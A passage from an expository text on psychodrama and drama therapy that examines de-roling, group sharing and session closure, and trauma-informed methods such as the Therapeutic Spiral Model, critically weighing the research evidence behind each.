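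Drama therapists use de-roling for more varied purposes than the brief ritual suggests. *Persona non grata* (2017), a systematic review by Savannagh Lassken, sorts the purposes found in the drama therapy literature into five: moving on from an enactment, sharing and reflecting, letting go of a character or an unpleasant sensation, setting boundaries to create distance, and learning from the character. Letting go of a character can conflict with learning from it.

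### The columbinus project

In autumn 2013 the theatre programme at Kansas State staged *columbinus*, a play based on the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, where two pupils killed other pupils and a teacher. The director, Jennifer Vellenga, was worried about her cast because they were close in age to the characters and some might have lived through the kind of bullying and stereotyping in the play. She invited Bailey, who had worked on de-roling for about 20 years, to teach the actors how to get out of role.

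The case comes from a Kansas State University news item, *Student's research project looks at how de-roling may help actors* (2014). Its general examples of de-roling are shaking out the limbs and body, and returning a character's prop or a piece of costume to the director, but it doesn't list the exercises the cast used. Vellenga wanted the students to be able to leave the play in the theatre each night.

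Daijah Porchia, a first-year theatre student, made the production her research project, with Bailey as her mentor. She interviewed six of the eight cast members about their experience of the show, how de-roling had helped them, how they personally came out of character, and whether they would do such an intense show again. She and Bailey planned to analyse the themes in the answers and compare them with answers from actors who had been in similarly intense productions without de-roling.

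The university gives no answers from the six, only their director's opinion. Vellenga believed that the techniques and the cast's deliberate support for one another helped them handle the play better. That may be right, but most casts don't agree to look after each other, and this support alone might explain the whole benefit. Vellenga had also arranged the training herself and had no second production for comparison.

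The interviews also have problems. The actors were asked how de-roling assisted them, which presupposes that it did. Two of the eight cast members are missing, and the university doesn't say why, so the person who had the worst time could be one of them. The interviewer and her mentor also hoped to show that all actors should learn de-roling. Because the mentor had taught the techniques, the actors may have answered kindly out of appreciation for her help.

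The comparison with other productions was the best part of the plan, because the six interviews alone could only show how a cast felt about an exercise. But the other actors would have had a different director, play and friends, so if they reported more trouble, de-roling would be only one possible explanation for the difference.

Porchia took up the subject because of Heath Ledger, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and died in January 2008, before the film came out. She thought he had been unable to separate the character from himself. The New York medical examiner attributed his death to an accidental overdose of prescription medicines, and the timing doesn't show that the intense role contributed to it. The theatre scholar Victor Ihidero tells the same story in nearly the same words in *Parting with the Part* (2020), so the two articles shouldn't count as separate evidence.

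Bailey later wrote an article with Paige Dickinson on the importance of de-roling safely, which appeared in the second volume of Woertendyke's *Methods* (2016), a journal of acting teaching. As Ihidero summarises it, they compare de-roling to a safety net that keeps fiction from getting tangled with reality, and warn that actors may move away from a role and unknowingly carry parts of the character into their personal lives. Bailey and Dickinson argue for de-roling, but Ihidero, who was looking for support for the practice, cites no comparison of casts from their article. The comparison that Porchia and Bailey planned doesn't seem to appear in the later literature.

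Porchia also contributed to a guide for performers on getting out of character, drawn up with Arts Centre Melbourne and available on the website TheatreArtLife (2024). The guide advises companies to discuss exit routines in rehearsal and to set aside time for them at the end. It also states that there are no formal research-based guidelines for getting out of character, and that its advice rests on anecdote and clinical experience.

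### The other evidence on whether de-roling works

No trial seems to have isolated the effect of de-roling by comparing people who de-roled with similar people who played similar roles but did not de-role. This is true of actors and seems to be true of therapy groups. The available studies address related questions, mostly whether roles carry over at all.

They probably do, at least for some actors. Arias quotes a student from a 1999 study by Burgoyne and colleagues who had played a character with a particular walk and noticed, while crossing the campus, that he or she was still walking that way and taking the character's bad attitude to everything. Actors call this boundary blurring. Arias also cites Geer's idea of an "emotional hangover". Geer argued in 1993 that applause and a director's praise reinforce the character's behaviour and obscure the actor's own. If so, an actor has a harder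 job than an auxiliary in psychodrama, because an auxiliary may play a stranger's mother once, for ten minutes, while the cast of *columbinus* had to return to the same parts the next night.

Surveys also show that actors have more mental health problems than other people, but we can learn little about roles from this. Arias reports a 2016 comparison by Robb, Due and Venning that linked actors' poorer wellbeing to unstable income, demands about their appearance and constant rejection, all of which can continue after an actor leaves a role. Bond, writing for practitioners of the Feldenkrais method, a kind of movement training, mentions a survey in which 25 per cent of actors reported debilitating performance anxiety. About 70 per cent of those surveyed had finished vocational training, and the survey ended with a call to teach actors to cool down. The call is reasonable, but performance anxiety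 mostly concerns going on stage, and de-roling happens afterwards.

A poster from Florida State University comes closer. In *The Black Artists Way*, Blidgen, Worth and Selmore studied Black actors in a production of August Wilson's *Fences* because, they argue, such actors often have to spend hours at a time inside racial trauma. Seven actors received de-roling techniques to use throughout the production. Before rehearsals, 75 per cent of those surveyed didn't know the concept of de-roling and none practised it, although 75 per cent used exercise or movement to prepare for a role or recover from one. Since 75 per cent of seven isn't a whole number, perhaps only four answered. Elsewhere, the poster says a third used physical activity. The survey took place before the actors tried the techniques, so it can't show whether they worked. It does suggest that actors rarely learn de-roling, which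 Bailey also complained about.

The most detailed account comes from Ihidero's workshop at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria, Nigeria, in February 2020. Over two weeks, male acting students performed female and other unfamiliar parts, including the insects in Tewfiq al-Hakim's play *Fate of a Cockroach*. Four days after the workshop, the tutors asked the students how they had got out of their roles. They said they handed over costumes and props, tried to forget, put away the script or took up another part. Many prayed not to live the character's life. They thought these methods worked, but admitted that they still answered to the names of characters they had played. The students who played the Cockroach King and his minister had begun to question existence, and felt that the king's catastrophic end awaited them too, however hard they tried to succeed.

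The tutors then took nine of the men through a longer exit. The men loosened their bodies and voices, replayed the intense scenes, and kept stopping to consider what the character had done. The pauses drew on Bertolt Brecht's idea that an audience should remain aware it is watching a play. Afterwards the students lay on the floor with soft music playing while a stage manager told them to imagine taking off the make-up, washing the character away and walking out through the entrance hut of the theatre. This final part took nearly 45 minutes.

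One student found it easy to leave the role. He imagined himself at home in the family compound, telling his relatives about the part, and they reminded him that it was only acting. The two others Ihidero quotes struggled. One said that the character refused to let him go, pointed out everything they had in common, and argued until he walked off in anger. The other said that he crawled towards the exit while the character pulled him back, and got his strength back once he was outside.

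Ihidero takes these reports as a sign that the method works, and the two men did feel that they had got away. But there was no comparison group, the tutors who ran the exercise also collected the answers, and nobody seems to have asked again a month later. The students had been told to picture the character as someone they could leave behind, and two of them then experienced the character as having a will of its own. An exercise like this might therefore make a role more like a separate person. Wiping one's sleeves and saying one's name, which gives the role nothing to reply to, might be safer for some people, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

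Another thesis, *Roleing In & Out of Character*, describes a year of "pre-roleing", a set of methods for entering a role with the exit already in mind. Its author had suffered from boundary blurring in a past part, and over the year found it easier to separate from characters. This is one person's experience, and the added acting practice may also have helped. But the idea is close to what psychodramatists say about the warm-up, and it would be easy to try.

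Gualeni, Vella and Harrington (2017), in *De-Roling from Experiences and Identities in Virtual Worlds*, argue that virtual reality is likely to worsen any dissociative effects it has as it becomes more accessible and immersive, and that games researchers have largely ignored how players enter and leave roles. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment. Everyone who uses virtual reality takes off a headset at the end, which is a firmer break than taking off a scarf. If people still have trouble coming back, removing the object isn't enough by itself.

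A proper trial wouldn't be very difficult. Medical schools hire people to act as patients so that students can practise on them, and several may play the same distressed patient on the same day. Researchers could randomly assign each actor either to say their own name, brush themselves down and hand back the hospital gown, or to take an ordinary break of the same length. Everyone would report that evening, and again a week later, on their mood and on any thoughts or habits left over from the part. This would separate the effect of the ritual from the effect of taking a break, which the *columbinus* project couldn't do. It wouldn't settle the question for psychodrama, where the part often touches on the player's own history.

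### Wanting to keep some of the role

A member who has just played a protagonist's self-love may have good reason to object to leaving the role. She may not have felt much self-love for years, and the director now wants her to brush it off her sleeves.

Blatner says she needn't give up everything. While de-roling, a player can say that she would like to hold on to certain aspects of the part, and the group can pause to spend time on the change from one role to the other. She might say that she is Mary, not Jodi's self-love, but would like to keep some of that self-love. This seems a good answer, though a partial one, because it ends the false identity and leaves the quality. She also makes the choice in front of the group, so others can remind her of it.

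Actors' experience gives this idea some support. Arias once played a confident, resilient young woman and found that she took on some of those traits in her own life. One of the two actors interviewed about *Fences* said that such roles gave a sense of connection to the past and to those who came before. According to Ihidero, Lassken defines de-roling as a transition or incubation period in which a person may gain insight by separating from a character, which is close to Blatner's view.

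Blatner's method works only on what the player has noticed. The student with the borrowed walk didn't choose it, and discovered it in the middle of the campus. Probably no one would have chosen to keep the Cockroach King's fate. A player may also choose badly. A timid man who has played Roy's father might enjoy being frightening and ask to keep the firmness, and he may misjudge how much of it is firmness. The group can help him judge, because they have seen him play the part.

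The objection also complicates the trial with the hired patients. If the researchers counted everything left over from a part, Arias's confidence would count as a failure of de-roling. They would have to ask people which effects they were glad of, and preferably ask more than once. Directors could also ask again at the next session. A player decides what to keep within a minute or two of the scene ending, when the part is still vivid, and someone who wanted to keep a stranger's anger on Tuesday may no longer want it by then.

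## Sharing and the end of the session: two cases in which it went wrong

Once the players have given up their parts and put the chairs back, everyone sits in a circle. Roy has just shown the group how he freezes in front of his boss and what he wanted to say to his father. The others have mostly spoken to him in role, but during sharing they speak as themselves and tell him what the scenes brought up from their own lives.

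Sharing can go wrong, even though it sounds simple. In one of Moreno's sessions, audience members analysed the protagonist and hurt her. In one of Blatner's, the group had no time to say anything, and a woman went home with the wrong idea of what they thought of her.

### The psychiatrists

Moreno ended his early sessions differently, by commenting on the protagonist's performance and interpreting it, and group members added their own observations. *The Quintessential Zerka*, a collection of Zerka Moreno's articles with her later comments, includes a 1944 piece that shows this older practice. Its subject is a 25-year-old second lieutenant, whom she calls Jack Roberts, who had to decide whether to marry while he was in the armed forces or wait for the end of the war. The article recommends "analyzing the performance immediately after completion" so that the subject gains some insight and can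 start retraining. She also studied how three audiences voted, so the people watching evidently gave some kind of verdict too.

Psychodramatists trace a change in sharing to a session in which the protagonist was a young woman and the audience included several psychiatrists. After the enactment, the psychiatrists offered interpretations and analyses without considering her feelings, which left her neglected, confused and hurt. Moreno lost patience. He asked whether they had children and how they got on with their daughters, and told them, "Here we share with our hearts, not our brains." From then on, sharing excluded professional interpretation and advice.

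Zerka Moreno passed the story on, and it has the neatness of a founding story. It leaves out what the psychiatrists said, so we can't tell whether they were wrong about the young woman, and a correct interpretation might have hurt her just as much. They were also doing roughly what Moreno himself had been doing for years, so his anger was a little unfair.

His questions were clever, though. A psychiatrist who has to tell a room full of colleagues how he gets on with his daughter is in something like the young woman's position, and he will probably speak about the young woman more carefully afterwards.

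Moreno also came to dislike the word "feedback", which reminded him of the noise two machines make when they interfere with each other. He preferred "love-back", and the Moreno Museum still explains sharing that way. The word is sentimental, but it describes a practical exchange. The protagonist has told the group something private, and they tell him something private in return.

Writers on psychodrama give several reasons for this protection. Blatner thinks people are much more exposed to others' judgements when they act a problem out than when they tell it as a story, because a storyteller can keep up verbal defences. Zerka Moreno, in *Psychodrama, Role Theory, and the Concept of the Social Atom* (1987), compares the protagonist to a patient recovering from surgery. The psychodrama director John Nolte, in *The Director*, describes the most successful protagonists as being in a state somewhat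 like hypnosis, in which they hand over part of their judgement to the director. If Nolte is right, a protagonist who has just left that state is badly placed to argue with a psychiatrist, even one whose claims make no sense.

### Mary's week

Blatner's case comes from a role-playing session with nursery school teachers, early in his career. They wanted to know how to arrange a meeting with an aggressive child's mother who didn't want to come. One group member played the mother, and several teachers took turns coaxing her or firmly instructing her. Then a teacher called Mary risked being "too hard" and told the mother to come in by a certain date or take the child out of the school.

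The teacher playing the mother furiously scolded Mary for being unreasonable. The group burst into applause. By then time was up, and everyone went home without any sharing.

Mary came back a week later and said she had been anxious ever since. She had taken the applause to mean that the group was on the mother's side and had rejected her for what she said. The others were surprised and told her that they thought her approach was the most effective one, and that they had been clapping for the other teacher's burst of anger. Blatner adds that the group was hungry for open emotion. He blames himself for her worry because he hadn't paced the session to leave time for sharing.

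Perhaps the teachers were being kind. Mary had just told them she'd had a bad week, and anyone who thought her too harsh was unlikely to say so then. But their explanation is plausible, since people do applaud a good outburst whatever they think of the argument.

With a quarter of an hour for sharing, Mary would probably have heard that other teachers had also wanted to give a parent an ultimatum, or had given one and regretted it. Somebody might have mentioned enjoying the shouting. The teacher who had played the mother could have stepped out of the role and told Mary she wasn't angry with her. She could also have said whether, as the mother, she would have come to the meeting. This matters because the scene showed only that Mary's ultimatum made the mother furious, and the group's praise for it doesn't change that.

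Unlike the young woman, who needed people to stop talking about her, Mary needed them to talk about something that had just happened to her. If the teachers had shared only old stories about difficult parents, Mary could have gone home as worried as before. Blatner allows for this, since he also wants members to use the sharing time to clear up misunderstandings by asking questions and giving feedback. A teacher who explains why she clapped is still talking about herself, even if she is describing the last ten minutes and not her past.

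Blatner's rule about applause would not have protected Mary. He discourages ritual clapping at the end of an enactment because he thinks it trivializes the work, but he permits a spontaneous burst during the scene, which is what Mary's group gave. Banning applause would be silly, but a director who hears it in the middle of a quarrel could ask, before anyone leaves, what people were clapping for.

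### What members may say

Directors ask group members to speak in the first person about their own lives and not to give advice. Blatner tells the group that the protagonist has shown them a very personal part of his life and is vulnerable to their comments, then asks what they have experienced that relates to it.

People break these rules without noticing, because an opinion can easily start with "I feel". Blatner's example is a member who says he feels that the protagonist was passive with his father, probably because of his relationship with his mother. This interprets the protagonist and reveals nothing about the speaker. Blatner says the director should interrupt abruptly, repeat that this isn't the time to discuss the protagonist's problem, and ask how the story touched the speaker's life. He recommends a gentler correction for someone who is describing his own feelings but says "you"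 out of habit. The director reminds him that he means "I", and most people then carry on without trouble.

Interrupting a well-meaning member abruptly can embarrass them, but if the director politely lets them finish the interpretation, the protagonist will have heard it.

Advice fits better earlier in the session, during the enactment. If a protagonist is stuck, Blatner asks several members to play his part in turn and show how they would handle the scene, while the protagonist watches and adopts what suits him. Blatner argues that spoken suggestions can sound like uninformed advice with a hint of reproach, whereas someone who gets up and struggles with the scene proves his good will. A member who thinks Roy should quote his colleagues' salaries can therefore try it on the stage boss, instead of saving the idea for sharing, when Roy would have to sit and listen to it.

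Role feedback is different from sharing, though directors often collect both in the same part of the session. The auxiliary who played Roy's father might report that he felt frightened when Roy raised his voice. This could be useful to Roy, who has probably never thought of his father as frightened. But the father on the stage is Roy's version of him, just as the boss was, and a protagonist who badly wants to know what his real father felt may forget this. Sharing as oneself carries less of this risk, because when the same man says he was afraid of his own father, everyone knows whose feelings he is describing.

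Blatner also describes how members, after sharing with the protagonist, may address the person who played, say, his father, and tell this father that they have a son like that too and have felt the same way. If a man in Roy's group has frightened his own children, he would find it hard to tell Roy that he identified with the father, but he could tell the father. As with role feedback, this puts the auxiliary back into a part he has just left.

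Rules like these can also make people self-conscious. Beran (2018), writing about sharing from the audience's side, remembers a group member at a residential session who shared and then said it "wasn't very good sharing". The comment stayed with Beran, who went on to ask what good sharing would be. That is a reasonable question for a trainee, but it seems a pity for a patient who has just described his divorce to judge how well he described it. A director who corrects people too often will probably encourage this.

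### Silence, and the time to get past it

Sometimes nobody speaks during sharing, and Blatner lists several possible causes. The group may not be warmed up, or its members may not trust each other enough. The enactment may have been too abstract, or the protagonist's situation too unlike theirs. The protagonist may have taken a position against the group's values, or the group may be angry with him or the director.

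If no one shares at first, Blatner suggests waiting at least a minute. A Japanese group he worked with went through an awkward silence and then shared at length and movingly, and he concluded that they needed a good deal of time. If waiting doesn't help, the director can ask the protagonist who he thinks was touched by the story, or tell him to look at the others' eyes. The director can also remind the group that the protagonist has given them a gift and that it would be unfair to give nothing back.

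The reminder about the gift may well get people talking, but it makes self-disclosure an obligation. It also works badly for some of the causes on Blatner's list. If the members are angry with Roy, or think he was wrong to shout at his father, a director who tells them they owe him something will get only polite responses. It might be better to say aloud that the group seems uncomfortable and ask why. Asking the protagonist to say who was touched has a similar weakness, because protagonists have to guess what other people are thinking, and Mary guessed wrong.

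All of this takes time, which is one reason Blatner wants at least 15 minutes for sharing. He offers no evidence for the figure beyond experience. In a group of ten, it allows a minute and a half each, with no time for silence. Other directors allow more. Anne Ancelin Schützenberger, who studied with Moreno, describes one possible plan in *The director*, in a conversation that ends a chapter by Karp: 20 minutes of warm-up, 20 minutes of psychodrama and at least 40 minutes of sharing.

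A director who has misjudged the time can still have members share in pairs or small groups, or let the protagonist choose a few people to hear from. The group can also repeat the step-in circle from the warm-up, this time with statements about the enactment. The circle takes a few minutes and wouldn't give Roy much detail, but he would see how many other people are afraid to ask for things. Any of these would probably have been better for Mary than no sharing, though in pairs she might have ended up with the one colleague who had said nothing and clapped loudest.

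### Back in the circle

Sharing also brings the protagonist back into the group as one of several people with problems. For most of the session Roy has been the centre of attention, and everyone has watched him be frightened. Nolte writes that protagonists often feel exposed when they come back from the stage, but that the fear of having revealed too much fades quickly as others describe similar experiences.

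Blatner has the director and the protagonist sit down together, and he often leaves an empty chair next to the protagonist so that a group member can come over and speak more personally in front of everyone. He lets how close people sit and whether they touch depend on the feeling in the room.

Sharing only partly makes Roy the group's equal again. The others choose what to reveal after watching him, whereas he had to go on with a scene whose direction he couldn't foresee. Some may offer a small, safe memory in response to his scene about a violent father. A member with a worse story can also make him feel that he has wasted everyone's evening. Directors seem to say little about this, perhaps because the rules of sharing forbid interpretation and advice but not competition.

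Zerka Moreno states that sharing "has been found to be the most healing aftereffect", but cites no study. No researcher seems to have asked clients specifically about this phase. The nearest finding comes from the Korean day programme described earlier, where audience members valued the sense that others had the same troubles. Sharing may well give people that feeling, but so may watching the enactment. The Moreno Museum suggests that the depth of the sharing can sometimes measure how effective the whole session was. That would be a poor measure, because a group can share deeply whether the enactment helped the protagonist or upset everybody.

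A questionnaire given as participants leave might miss a worry like Mary's, which grew over the following week. Blatner learned of it only because the group met again.

### When sharing starts another scene

A group member who shares may be as ready to act as the protagonist was an hour earlier. Blatner describes a member who weeps as he says that his mother never understood him either, that he rejected her, and that she is now dead. Since he is already warmed up, the director can make him the next protagonist. A long session may contain several psychodramas that start this way.

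Schützenberger does this on a small scale. She once directed a man who had arrived the day after his father's death because he couldn't get an earlier plane ticket. On the stage he spoke to his father as if he had arrived in time. Part of the group was crying, and during the sharing, seven or eight people each played a vignette of one to three minutes. They spoke to a dead father, mother, grandmother, neighbour or cat.

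She thinks these short scenes can have a large effect. In Buenos Aires, a woman told her that a vignette about having dropped out of university, during the sharing at a congress in Copenhagen years earlier, had led her to go back and finish. The woman had since become a psychologist. But people whose vignettes did nothing for them had no reason to tell her, so the story doesn't show how often the scenes help.

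Vignettes also make it harder for sharing to calm the group. Eight vignettes of up to three minutes could take 24 minutes, which fits into Schützenberger's 40 minutes but not Blatner's 15. Anyone who has just spoken to a dead parent may then need some sharing too. Schützenberger recommends vignettes partly because they catch people before they can build a defence, and because few people refuse one. These are also reasons for care, since a member who agreed to talk for a minute about his mother hasn't necessarily agreed to act out a meeting with her. A director with ten minutes left would do better to acknowledge what the member has said and offer him the next session.

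### Going home

After the sharing, the director still has to close the session. Blatner calls the main task re-entry, helping members think about how they will use what they have learned in everyday life. He considers it especially important after long or intense sessions. Roy's re-entry might include deciding when he will next see his boss and whether he really wants to ask that week. In groups where people have revealed less about themselves, a summary may be enough. A group that meets regularly can also agree on next week's theme or protagonist, so members know they will have another chance to talk.

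If the protagonist still seems shaky, Blatner may have each group member name something they like about the protagonist. Most people would enjoy this, but it resembles the praise that Mary's group gave her a week late. It would have reassured her about the group in general but might not have eased her worry about the applause.

Blatner has a technique called resentments and appreciations for feelings that members have about each other. The group stands in a circle, and people say directly what they resent or appreciate in each other, without having to resolve anything. Mary could have said that she resented the clapping, and the others could have explained. But the technique can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a member says that he resents how Nancy judged him and the session then ends, Nancy may have a week like Mary's. Blatner would keep the technique for ongoing groups that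 can follow up on what comes out.

The last step is often a ritual, such as holding hands in a circle. Blatner finds that people in an intimate group may resist leaving because they aren't used to that much closeness, and that a formal farewell helps. Everyone looks round the circle and says goodbye to each of the others, all at once if they like. This makes it harder for someone to slip out upset without anybody noticing. Karp's chapter includes a list of the qualities of a good director, which she drew up with Zerka Moreno and two others. One is knowing when to end, and they complain that many directors know where to start but not where to end. Karp also counts sentimentalising the end of a psychodrama among a director's faults, which is a risk when a closing ritual goes on for some time.

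### Analysis, later

Analysis still has value, but Zerka Moreno holds that discussion, interpretation and evaluation should come later, when the protagonist is less vulnerable, and that the protagonist is the best person to do the interpreting. She acknowledges that many protagonists are eager for analysis, but objects that doing it too early makes people intellectualise and that insight alone rarely heals anyone. Her 1944 article, by contrast, recommended immediate analysis because it would give the subject insight.

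Training groups need analysis because trainees have to learn why a scene worked. They do this in processing, a review of the director's choices that they usually keep separate from sharing. The director may be a member of the group, so the review can be hard on her as well as on the protagonist. Karp believes that many of the directors she trains have already suffered from criticism and judge themselves harshly, which makes them hesitate. If the group mixed processing with sharing, the trainee director would be waiting to be judged while she was supposed to be looking after the protagonist.

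The separation is harder to keep than it sounds. Suppose the trainer asks why the director took Roy to his father and not to an earlier boss. The question is about the director, but any honest answer is also about Roy, who is in the room and will meet these people again. A trainer can reduce the problem by letting Roy say first how the choice seemed to him, as Zerka Moreno advised, and by letting him leave if he has had enough.

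She doesn't say how long to wait. She writes in one sentence that analysis can begin once sharing has taken place, which might mean ten minutes later, but her comparison with surgery suggests a longer recovery. A drawback of waiting is that the group forgets why things happened in the order they did. Mary's week also suggests that some things shouldn't wait. An opinion about why Mary is so strict with parents could have waited a month or never been given, but she needed to know what the applause meant before she went home.

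## Working with trauma: a psychodrama group for abused women

The teachers could reassure Mary in a few minutes by telling her why they had clapped. A group has a harder task with a woman whose husband once seized her by the throat. If she re-enacts that evening, she may feel as helpless as she did then, and no explanation from the others will undo it. Therapists call this re-traumatisation, meaning that the treatment brings a trauma back so forcefully that it overwhelms the person again and may leave her worse off.

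The risk came up in a Romanian programme for abused women. *When You Thought That There Is No One and Nothing* (Bucuţă, Dima and Testoni, 2018) follows the programme from its first session to interviews held five years after its last.

### Twenty-five weeks

The women were clients of Home of Hope, a voluntary organisation that supports victims of domestic violence. In 2011 they could choose to join a psychodrama group or to receive only the organisation's other support, in which social workers helped each woman work out what she needed and brought in doctors, police officers, lawyers or child protection staff. Sixteen chose psychodrama and twenty chose the support alone. One woman left the psychodrama programme partway through, and the researchers dropped two women from the support-only group because their data were incomplete, which left 15 women in the psychodrama group and 18 in the other.

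The 15 women formed two groups, eight who lived at home and seven who lived in a shelter. They were between 19 and 45 years old, and nearly all had children. The psychodramatist had ten years' experience and worked under supervision. She met with each woman individually once before the groups began, and the groups then met for two hours a week for 25 weeks.

Bucuţă and colleagues divide the course into four stages, adapted from a well-known scheme of how groups develop. The group formed in sessions 1 to 6, settled how it would work in sessions 7 to 10, did most of its work in sessions 11 to 21, and came to an end in sessions 22 to 25. The women spent the first ten weeks, two-fifths of the course, getting ready. The plan resembles Hollander's curve for a single session, extended over half a year.

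Each meeting had a warm-up, an enactment by one protagonist or the whole group, sharing, and a closing ritual. The women used mirroring, role-play and role reversal. The therapist had the group act out the cycle of violence, and Diana (the names are pseudonyms) said she understood what was happening to her only when she saw it. In another exercise, Mona played herself five years ahead, in the job she hoped to have. When the researchers interviewed her five years later, she was working as a psychologist and said she was just where she wanted to be.

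The researchers gave both groups two questionnaires before and after the programme, one on spontaneity and one on psychological distress. Three months after it ended, they interviewed seven of the eight women who lived at home, each for an hour or more. In 2017 they interviewed six of the seven again.

### What the women found hardest

Most of the women arrived ashamed and suspicious. Maria wondered why strangers would treat her better than the man she had loved. She and the others gave the therapist much of the credit for changing this, and Maria said the therapist came closer to them "in steps of smoke".

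The opening games helped too. Paula said they brought relief and made it easier to open up. Ina found that they kept her attention on the room and off her troubles for a while, and Mona called them "an island of positive emotions, in a sea of negative emotions". Psychodramatists usually explain a warm-up as preparation for action. For these women it also seems to have been a rest from fear, which is perhaps more important in such a group.

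All the women found role reversal the hardest part, and the role they mention most is their own mother. With one exception, they came from families in which the mother and grandmother had also been victims, and several had learned at home to keep quiet and put up with abuse. Maria found it very disturbing to play her mother. Afterwards she thought that if a few minutes in the role were so hard, living it must be harder. About a year after the group ended, and after several failed attempts, she and her mother managed to talk. Mona also called these reversals some of her toughest moments, and said they helped her begin to understand her mother.

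The other positions were also difficult. Paula found it strange when a group member became her mother or her husband, and sometimes her hair stood on end. When Maria watched another woman drop to the floor and sob, she was frightened at first, then glad for her. At times Maria wanted to leave the group, telling herself "I can't take any more of that pain", but she kept coming.

Some of Maria's pain also continued after the session. She remembered crying in a session and again at home, then feeling lighter the next day and stronger the day after. She compared it to taking a shower after climbing out of a swamp, when the smell of the mud doesn't go away at once. For her the carryover was good. But the group met only once a week, and if she had felt worse on the second day than on the first, the therapist might not have known for several days.

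Bucuţă and colleagues conclude that role reversal could both heal and re-traumatise. They say they dealt with the risk by keeping strictly to the order of warm-up, enactment and sharing. They draw on attachment theory, which is about how people come to feel secure with others, and they count predictability among a person's core needs. A woman who has lived with sudden outbursts may find it easier to enter a frightening scene if she knows what will follow it every week. They report that all the participants found the physical activity at the start, and the sharing and rituals at the end, very useful. They quote several women on the games but none on the rituals, so it isn't clear whether the women valued the goodbye itself or knowing there would be one.

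The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Both psychodrama groups kept to the order, so there was no looser group to compare them with. Neither questionnaire was designed to measure flashbacks or dissociation (losing touch with what is going on). The researchers don't say why one woman left, and they interviewed nobody from the shelter, where the violence was probably more recent.

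One of their aims seems risky. They wanted the women to recognise their "co-responsibility" for their own subordination, meaning that mothers pass submission down to their daughters and a daughter can refuse to pass it on. This idea could encourage a woman who wants to raise her daughter differently. But a woman who has just played her own mother, who told her to suffer in silence, could easily take it to mean that the violence was partly her fault.

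### The questionnaires and the interviews

The questionnaires have a comparison group, which changes how the results look. Higher scores are better for spontaneity, and lower scores are better for the other two measures.

| Scale | Psychodrama: before | after | Support alone: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneity | 55.89 | 59.45 | 38.39 | 49.33 |
| Distress, total | 51.68 | 45.67 | 61.22 | 52.71 |
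| Problems and symptoms | 19.47 | 14.05 | 26.78 | 19.39 |

The first two columns alone don't establish that psychodrama relieved the women's symptoms, because the other two show that women who never joined a group also improved. These women improved by more points on all three scales, but they also started out worse on each and had more room to improve. After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the two sets of women. Spontaneity, which psychodrama is supposed to raise, hardly changed in the psychodrama group.

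The fall in symptoms was the only clearly significant change within that group (p = 0.03), but that was on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

This doesn't show that psychodrama added nothing. Thirty-three women are too few to detect a modest difference, and the women chose their own group. Those who volunteered to act in front of others had much higher spontaneity scores from the start, and may have been further along in their recovery.

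The interviews have no comparison group, so they can't show that the psychodrama group caused what happened afterwards. They can show what the women remembered as painful or useful, how they connected it with later decisions, and that great distress in a session can be followed by a benefit in the same person. By 2017 Maria and Ina described very different lives. Paula, Erna and Mona had changed some things, and Mioara had left a violent, alcoholic husband for another abusive man who drank. Five years is long enough for a new job or a grown-up child to make a large difference, and the women who had support without the psychodrama group might have told similar stories if anyone had interviewed them.

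The researchers turned to interviews because the therapists had seen more complex changes than the questionnaires showed. This was reasonable, since a spontaneity score wouldn't show that a woman had finally talked to her mother. Interviewing both the therapists and the women would have made the argument much stronger.

### When the protagonist isn't there for the ending

Closure, de-roling and sharing come after the scene, and they only work if the protagonist is mentally present enough to take part. A protagonist who dissociates during the scene may be unable to use them.

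In the early 1990s, Kate Hudgins, a clinical psychologist, and Francesca Toscani, a fellow psychodramatist, found that many protagonists in groups for trauma survivors could not remember parts of their own dramas. These protagonists had expressed intense feelings, often while holding a padded bat as a double urged them on. In *Containment = Safety with Action Methods*, Hudgins and Toscani (2014) concluded that the protagonists had been dissociating. A woman who can't remember confronting her father can hardly integrate what she felt, and when the others share, they are responding to a scene she has partly missed.

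Psychodrama also had a damaged reputation. Bessel van der Kolk, a leading trauma researcher, gave the keynote at a 1996 psychodrama conference in New York, where he watched several dramas and thought them dangerous. Hudgins and Toscani complain that he has condemned psychodrama ever since, based on that one experience. Their complaint is fair, but their own practice suggests they largely agree with him about the classical method.

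They are less careful with the brain research. They cite a 1996 imaging study, co-written by van der Kolk, as showing that uncontrolled catharsis overwhelms the brain. According to its title, the researchers used scripts to provoke symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) while they scanned people. That may show how strongly a reminder affects a traumatised person, but a person lying in a scanner is not acting out a scene, with or without catharsis.

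Their answer to the problem was the Therapeutic Spiral Model, a form of psychodrama for trauma that builds containment into the enactment. Its spiral has three strands, each made up of roles, unlike the spiral directors learn from Goldman and Morrison, which is a path of scenes. The first strand contains supportive roles that the director prescribes, including personal strengths, an observer who doesn't judge, and a manager of the person's defences. The second represents the trauma through a victim, a perpetrator and an authority who should have stepped in but didn't. The third represents what may grow out of the work, such as a good-enough parent.

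The director brings in the second strand only when the protagonist and the group can use the first. Roy also had strengths beside him when he faced his father, but they were optional, while here the director may not go on without them. According to PACEs Connection's *Therapeutic Spiral Model Keeps Trauma Survivors Safe While Healing*, therapists first assess which type of drama suits a client, and don't allow work on the core trauma until it is clinically appropriate. This limits how deep the work can go, which an agreed goal like Roy's does not.

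The model also changes the use of role reversal. In an ordinary session the protagonist often plays the other person straight away to show the auxiliary how, as Bob did with his boss. If the other role is an abuser or the protagonist herself as an abused child, the director first has her speak to that figure as her adult self. She plays the role only after she has shown that she can stand up to the abuser or comfort the child. Without that step, she may get stuck in the child's role, or playing the abuser may only give her practice in violence. Directors therefore use doubling and mirroring before reversal. The Romanian women might have found their mothers easier to play this way, though no one has tested this.

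A director can also use an empty chair for the perpetrator, as Roy's director might have done for his father. The protagonist then doesn't face a raised voice or an improvised threat, and nobody has to de-role afterwards. This can protect the audience too. In a group of abused women, several may see their own husbands in the woman who plays the husband, and may go on seeing them in her after she has said her name and brushed off her sleeves. Sometimes the protagonist is steady enough for such a scene but the audience isn't. However, a woman who needs to practise refusing a man who argues will eventually need a person opposite her, because a chair can't answer.

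### A double who stays

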